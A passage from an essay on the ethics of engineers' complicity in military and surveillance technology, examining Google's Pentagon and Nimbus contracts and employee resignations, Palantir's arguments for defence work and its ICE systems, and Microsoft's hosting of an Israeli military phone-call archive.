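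In April 2024 employees opposed to Nimbus occupied Google offices in New York and in Sunnyvale, California. Police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and, by the organisers' count, about 50 in all. The company said those fired had disrupted colleagues' work and blocked access to its offices, while the organisers said some of them had only been standing nearby.

These protesters were asking for much more than the 2018 petitioners had. Google only had to let a contract expire to leave Maven, but leaving Nimbus would have meant breaking a contract whose terms seem designed to stop a supplier from giving in to this kind of pressure.

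### From the 2018 principles to any lawful purpose

On 4 February 2025 Google published new AI principles without its earlier list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. He and the other founders had sold DeepMind to Google in 2014 on the condition that its technology would not be used for military purposes.

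In January 2026 the Pentagon gave its AI suppliers 180 days to accept an any-lawful-use clause, which lets a government customer use a product for any legal purpose. Anthropic, a rival laboratory, refused, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk". Some Google employees joined OpenAI staff in a letter against the Pentagon's demands. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reports that more than 600 Google employees sent Pichai a separate letter on 27 April. More than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories argued that Google could be certain of avoiding harmful uses only if it refused all classified work. By the next day they had learned that Google had signed an agreement with the Pentagon.

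The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's AI on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful operations, and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, said Google would have to remove a safeguard that prevented a lawful use (Beatrice Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). He thought OpenAI's contract, only part of which was public, offered a firmer guarantee against some kinds of mass surveillance.

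A limit to "lawful" uses rules out less than it seems to. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that American agencies may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which could amount to mass surveillance without breaking any law. On weapons, a DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal conceded that models like Google's Gemini are still too large and slow to run on a drone, but was more concerned about the precedent for later models.

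An engineer who improves Gemini is in some ways like Cisco's router programmer, since hospitals and schools use the same model. But she has read the news, so she can't claim the programmer's ignorance, even though she'll never learn what the Pentagon does with her work. An engineer who adjusts the filters at the government's request is much closer to Cisco's sales engineer, because he adapts the product for one customer. He may not know the purpose either, but he knows the customer wanted something the ordinary filters would block.

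### The company's case

Hassabis has given the fullest defence. He told an interviewer the world has become much more dangerous and nobody can take it for granted that democratic values will win, so Google needs to work with governments. He also said the company's principles had not changed, because the basic rule was always that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. Google did have such a rule in 2018, but it also had a list, since dropped, of things it would not do whatever the benefits.

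His argument against having a list is better. In the book *The Infinity Machine*, he says that people who draw bright lines years in advance will probably draw them in the wrong places. A company that swore off all weapons in 2018 might have had to refuse to help Ukraine shoot down missiles in 2022.

A Google spokesperson said the company was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of firms supporting national security, according to Tech Newsday's *Google DeepMind staff in London push to unionize over military AI concerns*. She added that Google remained committed to keeping its AI out of domestic mass surveillance and out of autonomous weapons that lack proper human oversight. Another spokesperson told the BBC that Google reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process and has safe channels for employees to raise concerns, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash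 Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

Google's supporters can also cite Apple, which in 2016 asked the courts to leave a hard question about security to elected representatives. An any-lawful-use clause leaves the limits on military AI to the same representatives, so an engineer who supported Apple then needs a reason to object now. One reason is that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could build a profile of a whole population from purchased data. She can also argue that a company may decline to sell something without breaking any law.

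Alex Turner, a research scientist who left DeepMind over the contract, raises the hardest objection for Hassabis. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he asks how Google can weigh the benefits of a use against its harms if it can't find out what the use is.

### The people who left

Turner began his campaign after federal agents shot and killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January 2026. He first wanted Google to stop selling cloud services to the Department of Homeland Security, then turned to the Pentagon contract. He thought Google had learned to withstand petitions and sit-ins. He also thought it would not care if 100 research engineers quit, but might care if it lost ten who were hard to replace, or even one.

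Turner chose Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of the Gemini project, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed a private petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. Turner also drafted 25 pages of contract language that would require human control over each use of force and forbid AI profiling of people who weren't already under investigation. Hassabis referred the draft to his policy staff, and Turner never heard that anyone had evaluated it. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

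Turner concludes that Dean probably never threatened to leave, because the final contract had no binding limits. But the outcome would look the same from outside if Dean had made the threat, Pichai had refused to give in, and Dean had stayed. The episode therefore doesn't test the theory that one irreplaceable person could have stopped the deal. Turner didn't rely on a larger group because he thought Google could offer a few senior people $15 million each to stay, and the others, unsure who was still committed, would give up.

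Turner may have had some effect on the Pentagon. He recruited Dean and eight of the 18 DeepMind employees who signed the brief. The *New York Times* reported in March that the brief had added to some officials' doubts about Google, which went back to the company's exit from Maven. Eight years later, the 2018 petition was still making Google look like an unreliable supplier. That reputation might have slowed the negotiations, but it might also have pushed Google to accept weaker limits than OpenAI did to prove itself.

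TechSpot's *Android engineer leaves Google amid concerns over defense partnerships* reported that René Mayrhofer, a director in Android security and a self-described pacifist, resigned in June. He said management had "lost its moral compass". Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher, resigned in early October. He told the BBC that Google's oversight was not good enough for military and classified settings.

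Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned on 20 October. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity more efficiently. She told Breese that she first learned about Nimbus while at home with her first baby during the war in Gaza, which she regards as a genocide. When she returned to work in August 2025, she urged her team to act. A senior manager refused to let her discuss Nimbus in a team meeting, and she said that Google deleted links she posted containing the word "genocide" because it considered the word aggressive.

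The Google DeepMind engineer signed the letter to Pichai. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon contract became public and used sick leave and holiday until she resigned, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In her farewell letter, she wrote that she no longer believed the company's technology would benefit society overall.

No army needed Liguori's power-grid research. On Gardner's view, which requires a causal contribution, she would seem to have no share in what the Israeli or American military did. On Kutz's view she might have a share, because she knowingly did her part in Google's business, but then so would the company's cooks. Liguori called her work "building the nice face of the devil", meaning that projects like hers made the company look good. The physicists who boycotted Star Wars had a similar concern about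 lending it their universities' prestige. Improving the company's image is a real contribution but a small one, and even if Liguori had stayed, she would have been less complicit than the people who ran the Nimbus servers.

Her departure can't have directly deprived the Pentagon of anything. A colleague told the BBC that if many people who had signed up for DeepMind's original mission left, "a pipeline of people" at the start of their careers could replace them.

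### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman named these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Exit means leaving an organisation that is getting worse, and voice means protesting from within. The possibility of exit can strengthen voice, because managers listen more carefully to people who might leave. But exit can also weaken voice, because the people who care most are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, whose most demanding customers stopped complaining and left once they could send their goods by road. The railway had public money to fall back on, so it lost its best critics but was under little pressure to improve.

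Hirschman was also suspicious of people who stay. Some officials in President Johnson's administration opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign, and he observed that they could always tell themselves things would be worse without them. Staying seemed more important as the policy got worse. Hassabis has said that after failing to win DeepMind a separate legal structure, he decided to build trust with Google so that he would be "at the table" when a safety question came up. Turner asks what this has produced, given that the contract has no binding limits. Hassabis could fairly answer that outsiders rarely hear about what he has prevented, but he could give the same answer if he had prevented nothing.

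An engineer who leaves Google still lives in a world where armies use its software, whereas a customer who leaves a bad railway no longer has to ride on it. Hirschman saw that when people can't fully exit, they have a reason to keep protesting from outside. DeepMind's contracts made that risky, because a non-disparagement clause banned staff for life from criticising Google. Liguori spoke to the press despite the clause. She said that she had been prepared to be fired for her activism, but that "being sued by Google is different".

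Other employees were already challenging the clause. Dozens had discussed it in an internal group, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*, according to a Washington Post report summarised in InternetUA's *Працівникам Google заборонили розповідати про ШІ* (2026). In early November, about two weeks after Liguori's resignation, a Google executive told British staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised Google. The company also agreed to ease the terms for new hires, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026).

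This is the clearest concession that Google's dissenters won in 2026, and the people who won it had both resigned and spoken out. But Google has not rewritten the older contracts, which remain in dispute according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), and a promise not to enforce a clause is easier to withdraw than a change to its text. The promise also covers only leavers, so it doesn't protect people who still work there. British law already voids any term that stops workers from reporting crimes or dangers through the proper channels, but a moral objection to a lawful contract may not qualify.

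Some of those who stayed have tried to make it safer to object by unionising. On 5 May 2026 DeepMind employees in Britain asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). CWU members at DeepMind had backed the bid by 98%, Fortune (2026) reported, though union members were likely to support it. The employees want Google to end the use of its AI by the American and Israeli militaries. They also want the right to decline work that violates their moral beliefs, according to Gizmodo. That right would let an engineer avoid complicity without losing her job, but Google could give the work to somebody else. Only the demand to end military use would affect what the militaries get. In November a third union, Prospect, won the right to speak to Google's British staff under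 new access rules, as Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules* reported. This does not include the right to bargain for them.

### Why the petition worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **What the signers wanted** | An end to Maven and a ban on building warfare technology | A refusal of all classified work |
| **Signatures** | About 4,000 | More than 600, rising to about 1,000 after the deal |
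| **Share of staff at Alphabet, Google's parent** | About 1 in 20 | About 1 in 200 at most |
| **What Google did** | Let the Maven contract run out | Signed the contract |

The shares assume a workforce of about 85,000 in 2018 and 190,000 in 2026. On these figures, the later protest was roughly a tenth as large relative to the company. A DeepMind researcher told Beatrice Nolan that Google never clearly announced the negotiations to its staff, and that some employees didn't know about the letter. Part of the answer may be that Google faced a much smaller revolt, but that doesn't explain why the revolt was smaller.

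Money explains little about Google's decisions on military contracts. Google told its staff in 2018 that Maven was worth only about $9 million, but leaked emails showed that managers hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. Google gave it up anyway, and then abandoned its bid for the $10 billion cloud contract as well. In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google an AI contract worth up to $200 million. Alphabet's revenue that year was about $400 billion, so it could have afforded to lose that contract too.

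Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, blames layoffs and cost-cutting for weakening workers' position. This is convincing for ordinary programmers, but leading AI researchers are in a different market. Turner notes that those who move to a competitor usually collect a large bonus. However, their threat to leave has lost some moral force, because most of the competitors who would hire them have signed similar contracts.

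She also told Beatrice Nolan that after Maven, Google closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. The 2024 dismissals probably frightened people too, although Google fired those protesters over sit-ins rather than petitions. Together these changes fit the fall in signatures better than any other explanation, but they don't explain why Google disregarded the people who did sign, including directors and vice presidents.

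By April 2026, competitors had already agreed to the Pentagon's terms, so Google could say it was only doing what everyone else did. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May covered eight companies. But rivals can't fully explain the difference from 2018, because the employees who signed that year's letter had already named two of them. The consequences of refusing had also changed. Refusing one project would no longer earn Google much of a reputation for restraint, and would instead make it stand out alongside Anthropic as a company that the government was punishing.

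That makes politics the most plausible reason for ignoring the signers. In 2018 Google risked some criticism and the loss of a customer. By 2026 the Pentagon had just ordered its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, and Google was fighting the same government in antitrust cases. But politics can't be the only reason, because Google had dropped its list of forbidden applications a year before the Pentagon threatened anyone.

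Google did turn down one weapons project in 2026. On 11 February it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, after its entry had advanced. Bloomberg reported that this followed an internal ethics review, though Google officially cited a lack of resources. The job market, the closed forums and the administration were the same in February as in April, so they don't explain why Google left the contest but signed the April contract. The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic may explain it, since the Pentagon hadn't yet carried it out in February. But the contest also had a stated purpose that a reviewer could object to, as Maven had in 2018. The April contract covers all lawful uses, so Google's reviewers may never get to assess a specific use such as a drone swarm.

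## Palantir and the case for building

Alex Karp thinks engineers who refuse military work have more to explain than those who accept it. He runs Palantir, which took over from Google as Maven's best-known contractor. In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Karp and Nicholas Zamiska, Palantir's head of corporate affairs, argue that the software industry has an "affirmative obligation" to support the state that made its rise possible. A 22-point summary of the book that Palantir posted in April 2026 soon drew 32 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Palantir also makes software that American immigration officers use to find people to deport.

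### A debt to the country

The book begins with history. In the late 1950s Fairchild, a pioneer of the computer chip, was building reconnaissance equipment for the CIA's spy satellites. For a time after the Second World War, all the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from what is now Silicon Valley. Karp and Zamiska complain that the industry has forgotten this and that its best engineers build photo-sharing apps. These engineers enjoy "the protection of the American security umbrella", they write, and bear none of its costs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

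1. American engineers owe their prosperity and safety to a state that funded their industry and still defends it.
2. People who benefit this much from a common effort owe a share of the work.
3. For engineers, that share is building what the state needs for its defence.
4. So engineers ought to build it.

The history supports the first premise, though more strongly for the industry than for a programmer who joined it last year. The second has long been disputed. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening, but you never agreed to take a turn, and Nozick thought you didn't owe them one. Defence creates a stronger case for a debt than street entertainment, because nobody can do without it. But engineers already pay for it through their taxes, as people in other jobs do.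 Palantir's summary also calls for universal national service, according to Particle News. That might share the burden fairly, but it would apply to people in other jobs too, so it doesn't show that engineers owe anything extra.

The third premise is the weakest. Pedersen's *A Republic, If You Can Build It* rewrites Palantir's summary so that engineers repay their debt by repairing the country. Karp and Zamiska can hardly object, since they too complain that medicine and education had to wait while engineers built apps. They also say that Silicon Valley could not have risen without the protection of individual rights against the state. An engineer who thinks a surveillance programme violates those rights could therefore cite the debt as her reason to refuse to build it.

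It is still somewhat unfair for a profession to rely on an army and refuse to help it. If every capable engineer refused all defence work on principle, a democracy under attack would suffer. The profession therefore has a reason to make sure that somebody does the work, and willing engineers have a good answer to anyone who calls all such work shameful, but this doesn't oblige each engineer to volunteer.

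### Deterrence

Karp and Zamiska also argue that AI is beginning to replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, according to Shortform's *1-Page Book Summary of The Technological Republic*. Fortune (2026) reported that Karp once told investors Palantir's mission was to "scare enemies and, on occasion, kill them". The deterrence argument has four premises: governments rarely attack countries they expect to lose to, AI weapons will increasingly decide who would win, a democracy will have the best AI weapons only if its best engineers build them, and preventing a war is worth the risks of building them.

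If deterrence works, nobody uses the weapon and the engineer isn't complicit in any wrong. That makes the deterrence argument more attractive than most defences of weapons work. But deterrence depends on what the enemy believes, and a foreign government can't judge the quality of targeting software as easily as it can count missiles from a satellite. Demonstrating the software might show that government how to defeat it. Fichtelberg adds that even purely defensive technology can make war more likely by making leaders feel invincible. A rival may also respond by building weapons faster, as opponents of the Star Wars missile defence programme warned.

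An engineer therefore has to make the case for a particular weapon against a particular threat. She could do so quite easily for a system that shoots down missiles aimed at a city. But the argument is about foreign armies, so it doesn't cover everything a company sells to a government.

### Precision

An engineer may argue for building weapons software because it might help soldiers hit their target and spare the school next door. Her argument needs three premises: that the state will use force whether or not she helps, that her software reduces the number of innocent people each attack kills, and that it doesn't increase the number of attacks enough to cancel that reduction.

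Suppose an air force makes 100 strikes a month, each killing two civilians on average. New software halves that average but finds targets quickly enough for 300 strikes a month. Civilian deaths rise from 200 a month to 300. In general, software that cuts civilian deaths per strike by a factor of *k* lowers the monthly total only if the number of strikes grows by a factor of less than *k*. A supporter could answer that more strikes may end a just war sooner, in which case the monthly figure is the wrong measure.

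Schwarz, in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, also doubts that the software makes each strike safer. She points out that AI can fail badly in the confusion of battle, and cites an experiment in which researchers fooled an image-recognition program into labelling a turtle as a rifle. Image recognition has improved greatly since she wrote, around 2020, so this is no longer her best point. She also argues that officers who receive a fast stream of suggested targets lose practice in moral judgment and start to treat killing as a problem of efficiency. If so, the software weakens the human check that is supposed to catch its mistakes. She doesn't measure this effect in officers, but the worry is plausible for a system built for speed.

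The precision argument is very strong when more precise weapons would not change the targets or the number of strikes. In that case, an engineer who could replace an unguided bomb with a guided one would need a good reason not to.

### Rivals abroad and rivals at home

Palantir warns in its summary that America's adversaries won't pause to debate whether to build AI weapons. The premises are that foreign engineers will build them regardless, that American refusals would leave the United States weaker, and that the world would be worse if a dictatorship had the advantage. Many people accept all three. But "the enemy will do it" would justify copying anything an enemy does, including using poison gas, so the argument needs some limit on which weapons are acceptable.

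The domestic version is the older chemist's warning to George, applied to companies. If one company refuses the contract, a less careful one will take it and leave out the safeguards. An engineer can't use both versions to defend the same contract, because the foreign one assumes her refusal would deprive the state of something, while the domestic one assumes the state would get it from somebody else.

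ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency, has in effect tested whether it can do without Palantir. In late 2022 it replaced FALCON, Palantir's analysis tool, with one it was developing itself. 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database* reproduces an internal page from 2025 that explained Palantir's work for ICE to its staff. According to Palantir, FALCON had almost 3,700 active users, and the replacement had only a small fraction of that after five years of development. ICE then returned to Palantir, justifying a new contract without competition by calling the company the "sole provider capable" of meeting its needs.

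Palantir and ICE both had an interest in claiming that only Palantir could do the work, since Palantir wanted the contract and ICE needed an excuse to skip the bidding. But if the claim is true, no unscrupulous rival was ready to take over in 2025, and a refusal by Palantir might have delayed the project considerably. Palantir would then have to defend the project on its merits, because it could not argue that a worse company would have built it anyway.

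Karp has also warned, according to Fortune (2026), that if AI companies destroy white-collar jobs and refuse to serve the military, left and right will unite to nationalise them. This argument against refusing mainly concerns the industry's own interests, although a supporter could add that a nationalised company would have even less freedom to set limits.

### From a health record to a case file

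Palantir has run ICE's main case system, Investigative Case Management (ICM), since 2014. The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC, 2026), a Quaker organisation, reports that ELITE, an app for finding people to arrest, dates from September 2025.

ELITE starts with records that people often gave to the government for other reasons. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* reported that the app receives addresses from the federal health department. According to Fortune (2026), these include data from Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The app also uses immigration files and a source called CLEAR, probably a commercial database. AI software extracts the addresses and standardises them. The app then scores how likely each person is to live at the address and maps the person. An officer can open a dossier with a name, photograph, date of birth and immigration number, or look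 for neighbourhoods with many possible targets. Officers choose which leads to follow and share them with other offices.

Once ICE opens a case, the file goes into ICM. Agents can look up information there including a person's relatives, employers, phone records and immigration history, according to Feng and Stanley (2026) in *All the Ways Palantir is Assisting Trump’s Abusive Removal Campaign*. They can also add files taken from seized phones. Supervisors review and approve cases in the same system, and a daily export feeds a program that looks for connections between people, according to OrangeSlices' *DHS ICE awards Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) prototype contract to Palantir*. ImmigrationOS, which ICE ordered in 2025, is meant to help the agency choose whom to arrest, match detainees with detention space and transport, and track people who leave on their own.

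The contract values below come from Feng and Stanley, a WIRED article reposted by Wancore, and Tang's *ICE cancels a $5 million to $10 million visa-vetting competition* (2026).

| Date | What ICE agreed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | A new contract for work on ICM | About $17 million |
| September 2023 | The largest of five increases before 2025 | $19 million |
| April 2025 | ImmigrationOS, with a prototype due that September | $30 million |
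| By March 2026 | The whole contract, which runs to September 2027 | More than $145 million |
| October 2026 | Moving the tracking of visa screening to Palantir without competition | No price published |

Palantir's internal page gives a reasonable defence of this work. ICM supports investigations of human trafficking and child exploitation, and since 2024 ICE has also used it to investigate complaints that its staff abused detainees. In 2025, Palantir's first three weeks of work on the new system concerned people who already had a final order to leave the country. Both parties had campaigned on stricter enforcement. The precision argument also applies to immigration, since better data should mean fewer arrests of the wrong person.

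The third premise is again the difficulty, because ELITE also helps ICE find what 404 Media called "target rich" areas, so it can raise the number of arrests as well as their accuracy. ICE agents testified in court that the app counted everyone in a place who had an "immigration nexus", a category that includes naturalised American citizens.

Feng and Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union think a supplier is more to blame if it stimulates demand, builds to order, has rare expertise, or tailors its product to abusive tactics. They admit they don't know whether all of these apply to Palantir, but ICE's contract papers are evidence that the company builds to order and has rare expertise. If the arrests are wrong, an engineer who builds ELITE is much closer in blame to Cisco's sales engineer than to its router programmer.

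### Restraint from inside

Some Palantir engineers would say they do more good by staying than they could by leaving. Access controls let a customer decide which records each officer may open, and audit logs record who looked at what. A privacy and civil liberties team advises on sensitive projects. Karp has said the tools let officials see "only what ought to be seen".

At least one control seems to have worked. ICM suspended accounts when an employee's background check expired or the employee left the government, according to Biometric Update. FALCON, also built by Palantir, had no automatic way to do this, and ICE conceded in a 2020 email that the system didn't fully meet federal security rules. The difference shows that engineers' decisions about access can matter.

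Safeguards matter only while the customer cooperates. In *ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026), five ICE officials said that every deportation officer's phone comes with Palantir's ELITE app. Some of those officers had not cleared their background checks. Palantir told its staff in 2025 that it was helping ICE update its privacy assessments, but the government never published the one the law requires for ELITE. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, the app's user guide indicates that officers may need to turn off its normal safeguards during "special operations" against predefined groups.

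DHS, the department that oversees ICE, says that ELITE outputs only address data and that officers check it before they act. This limits which decisions are left to the AI, but not how many people ICE looks for.

Judge Vince Chhabria set the clearest limit on the data in December 2025, when he ruled that health officials could give ICE only certain Medicaid details about immigrants without lawful status. In January they sent a file on millions of people, including some in the country legally, and ICE passed it to Palantir. NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026) reports that ICE had shared the file in a Microsoft Teams chat, where a database's access controls don't apply. Palantir said that its customers control their own data and that it had purged the file on the government's instructions. In July ICE found that half a dozen of its own users still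 had copies.

There seems to be no public account of Palantir's controls or its civil liberties team preventing a search or an arrest. Such a case might well stay secret, but the company would have good reason to publicise it. The best example of restraint is Palantir's refusal of certain contracts in 2020 because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement". In February 2026 New York City's comptroller, who oversees pension funds that own Palantir shares, reminded the company of that refusal and called its new work for ICE's deportation branch a reversal of that position.

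Palantir acknowledges on an internal page that many risks "will not be within our means to address" and that deportation operations will include failures. An engineer who stays to restrain ICE should therefore be able to name something she can stop.

### Dissent at Palantir

In May 2025 thirteen former Palantir employees published a letter opposing the company's direction. They accused large technology companies, including Palantir, of normalising authoritarianism "under the guise of a 'revolution' led by oligarchs", which also appears in a WIRED interview with Karp reposted by Basic Glitch. Karp disclosed that other employees had left over the company's work with the Israeli military. He answered that a company that provokes no opposition is probably doing something wrong. That may be true, but the same argument would excuse any company with enough critics.

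Current employees objected too. WIRED reported in January 2026 that after Alex Pretti's death in Minneapolis, staff questioned the ICE contracts on Palantir's internal chat and managers defended the work. Feng and Stanley also mention "dissension and doubt" among employees that March. After its internal page leaked, the company had said it held debate about its work "sacred". Debate helps engineers decide whether to stay, but the contracts kept growing. ICE moved its visa-screening records to Palantir that October.

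In November 2026, after the Republicans lost the midterm elections, Karp agreed with President Trump that the immigration crackdown had gone too far. "I'm glad he's saying in public now what I've been saying in private," he told Politico, as quoted in Raw Story's *CEO who powered ICE's technology now says Trump's deportations went too far* (2026). Palantir had just hired a former Democratic senator as an adviser while congressional investigations loomed, and sceptics thought the timing explained his change of tone.

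If Karp did object in private, he was in the position of the officials Hirschman described, who opposed the Vietnam War but stayed. He also had more power than any of them, because he could have threatened to withhold ImmigrationOS from an agency that said it had no other supplier. He has not said that he made that threat. If his objections achieved so little, an ordinary Palantir engineer could reasonably ask whether her quiet objections would achieve anything.

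### Just wars and lasting designs

Fichtelberg judges whether weapons work is acceptable by whom it arms. He argues that an engineer who knowingly arms an aggressive state shares the blame for its violence, just as someone who sells guns to a street gang shares the blame for the gang's violence without choosing its targets. An old objection is that even soldiers don't answer for their leaders' decision to go to war, and engineers are further from that decision. Fichtelberg replies that engineers can choose their employer. He also warns that a patriotic engineer's company may sell to many governments.

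The weapon matters as well as the buyer. Fichtelberg thinks it is always wrong to develop biological, chemical or nuclear weapons for use, because nobody could use them justly. He calls others "morally mixed", such as landmines, which maim civilians for decades but may be defensible in a sealed zone like the border between the two Koreas. Targeting software is hard to place on this scale because a change of settings can make a careful system indiscriminate. Engineers should therefore ask what the software permits as well as what the customer says it is for. The same question applies to ELITE, although it is used for deportation rather than war.

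The Australian philosopher John Forge goes much further. In *Designed to Kill* (2012) he argues that it is wrong to design weapons even for the just side in a war. Weapons are means of harming people, so providing them needs a justification, usually that they will prevent greater harm. Forge thinks a good cause can't justify designing them, because the designer produces a method as well as an object and can't control who uses that method after the war. Soviet engineers developed the Kalashnikov rifle in the 1940s to defend their country, and armies, militias and criminals all over the world have used it since.

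Defenders of weapons design reply that some future users will be defending themselves, so uncertainty about future users is a reason for building weapons as well as against it. They add that losing a just war also has effects that last for generations, and that withholding one more design may protect nobody if the other side already has a similar weapon. Together these replies seem enough to defeat an absolute ban, at least for a country facing conquest. But engineers still need to consider later users, which they are likely to forget under the pressure of a war.

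Forge's argument seems to apply to software too, even though software needs updates that a supplier can stop providing, while a rifle works for decades without its designer. The history of ICM suggests that a customer's purpose can change while the supplier goes on maintaining the system. Palantir's engineers spent years supporting investigations of traffickers and drug smugglers. In 2025 the company told its staff that the new deportation work was "substantially distinct" from what it had done before, and built ImmigrationOS on the same system.

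## Microsoft and the Israeli military's phone-call archive

Microsoft says it didn't know what Unit 8200, the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, was storing on its servers, whereas Palantir's engineers know that ICE uses their software to find people to deport. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that the unit was keeping a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Seven weeks later Microsoft cut the unit off from some of its services. According to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*, this was the first known case of an American technology company halting services to the Israeli military since the war in Gaza began. Microsoft had promised its customers not to look at their data, which raises the question of whether a supplier can be complicit in something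 it has chosen not to see.

### A million calls an hour

Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rents out storage and computing power in the company's data centres. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* draws on interviews with 11 people from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence, and on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the *Guardian*. In late 2021 Yossi Sariel, then commander of Unit 8200, met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, at the company's headquarters and won support for a separate, customised area of Azure. A team of Microsoft engineers, some of whom had served in the unit, then worked with the unit daily. Several Israeli sources said one goal was to store "a million calls an hour".

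By July 2025 Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. The documents don't show how much of this belonged to Unit 8200, because dozens of Israeli army units had bought cloud services from Microsoft.

The unit's own servers could store the calls of tens of thousands of people it had listed as suspects. Moving to Azure let it store the calls of millions, so officers could go back and listen to what people had said before anyone suspected them. Sariel had wanted something like this since a wave of stabbings in 2015, when many of the attackers were teenagers unknown to the security services. The best argument for the archive is that it could help against attackers who aren't on a list of suspects, and several sources insisted that it had saved Israeli lives. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from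 using Azure* warned that losing it could harm Israel's security.

Three people in Israeli intelligence said the unit's archive had helped officers plan lethal air strikes in Gaza and often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone but lacked a good enough reason, the archive was "where they find the excuse". Years of a person's phone calls will probably include something that sounds suspicious.

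The unit also failed to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and Sariel later resigned over it. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) notes that critics blamed the unit for relying too much on technology. The failure weakens the claim that recording everyone keeps a country safe, though the archive may still have stopped some attacks.

The Israeli military first said that it works with companies under legally supervised agreements and follows international law. After the article came out, it also said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. Microsoft soon contradicted this by confirming that the defence ministry had used Azure storage in the Netherlands.

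### Two reviews

Microsoft employees had been objecting to the company's Israeli contracts since at least 2024, when some of them founded the group No Azure for Apartheid (The National, 2026). The AP had then reported that internal Microsoft data tied several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*.

In May 2025, after interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents for a first review, Microsoft (2025) said it had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used Azure or its AI to target or harm people in Gaza. It acknowledged that it couldn't see what customers did on their own servers or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. The archive was on Microsoft's own servers, so neither gap explains why the reviewers missed it.

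Protesters interrupted Nadella's speech at a conference that month. Ynetnews' *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* reports that Microsoft fired two engineers who had disrupted its fiftieth-anniversary celebration. On 15 August, nine days after the *Guardian* published its story, the company announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. Protesters also camped at Microsoft's headquarters that month and held a sit-in inside the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired two of the people who entered the office.

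On 25 September Smith told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the defence ministry. The investigators had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including records of the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith said Microsoft did not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians" anywhere in the world.

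The cut-off was narrow. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, the company still provides the ministry with software, professional services, cloud services and AI services, including translation, and helps defend Israel against cyberattacks. Berger asks whether a company that objects to a surveillance programme should also worry about the programme's use of Word and Excel. A spreadsheet seems a much smaller contribution than a custom-built archive. Translation is a harder case, because the military reportedly used Azure to transcribe and translate what it intercepted, and Microsoft hasn't said which AI services it disabled.

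In May 2026 Microsoft announced that Alon Haimovich, its general manager in Israel, was leaving. Microsoft's *Israel Subsidiary Leadership Changes* (2026) praised the growth he had achieved. Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that he left after investigators from headquarters examined whether his office had been open about how the ministry used Azure. It also reported that several managers in the office's governance department had left. Microsoft declined to comment.

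The National asked whether Haimovich was a scapegoat. He had joined Microsoft Israel as head of its public-sector business before the 2021 meeting, so he was probably involved. But according to the leaked documents, Nadella called the partnership "critical" at that meeting. Microsoft says Nadella attended for only ten minutes, and denies that its leaders supported the surveillance project.

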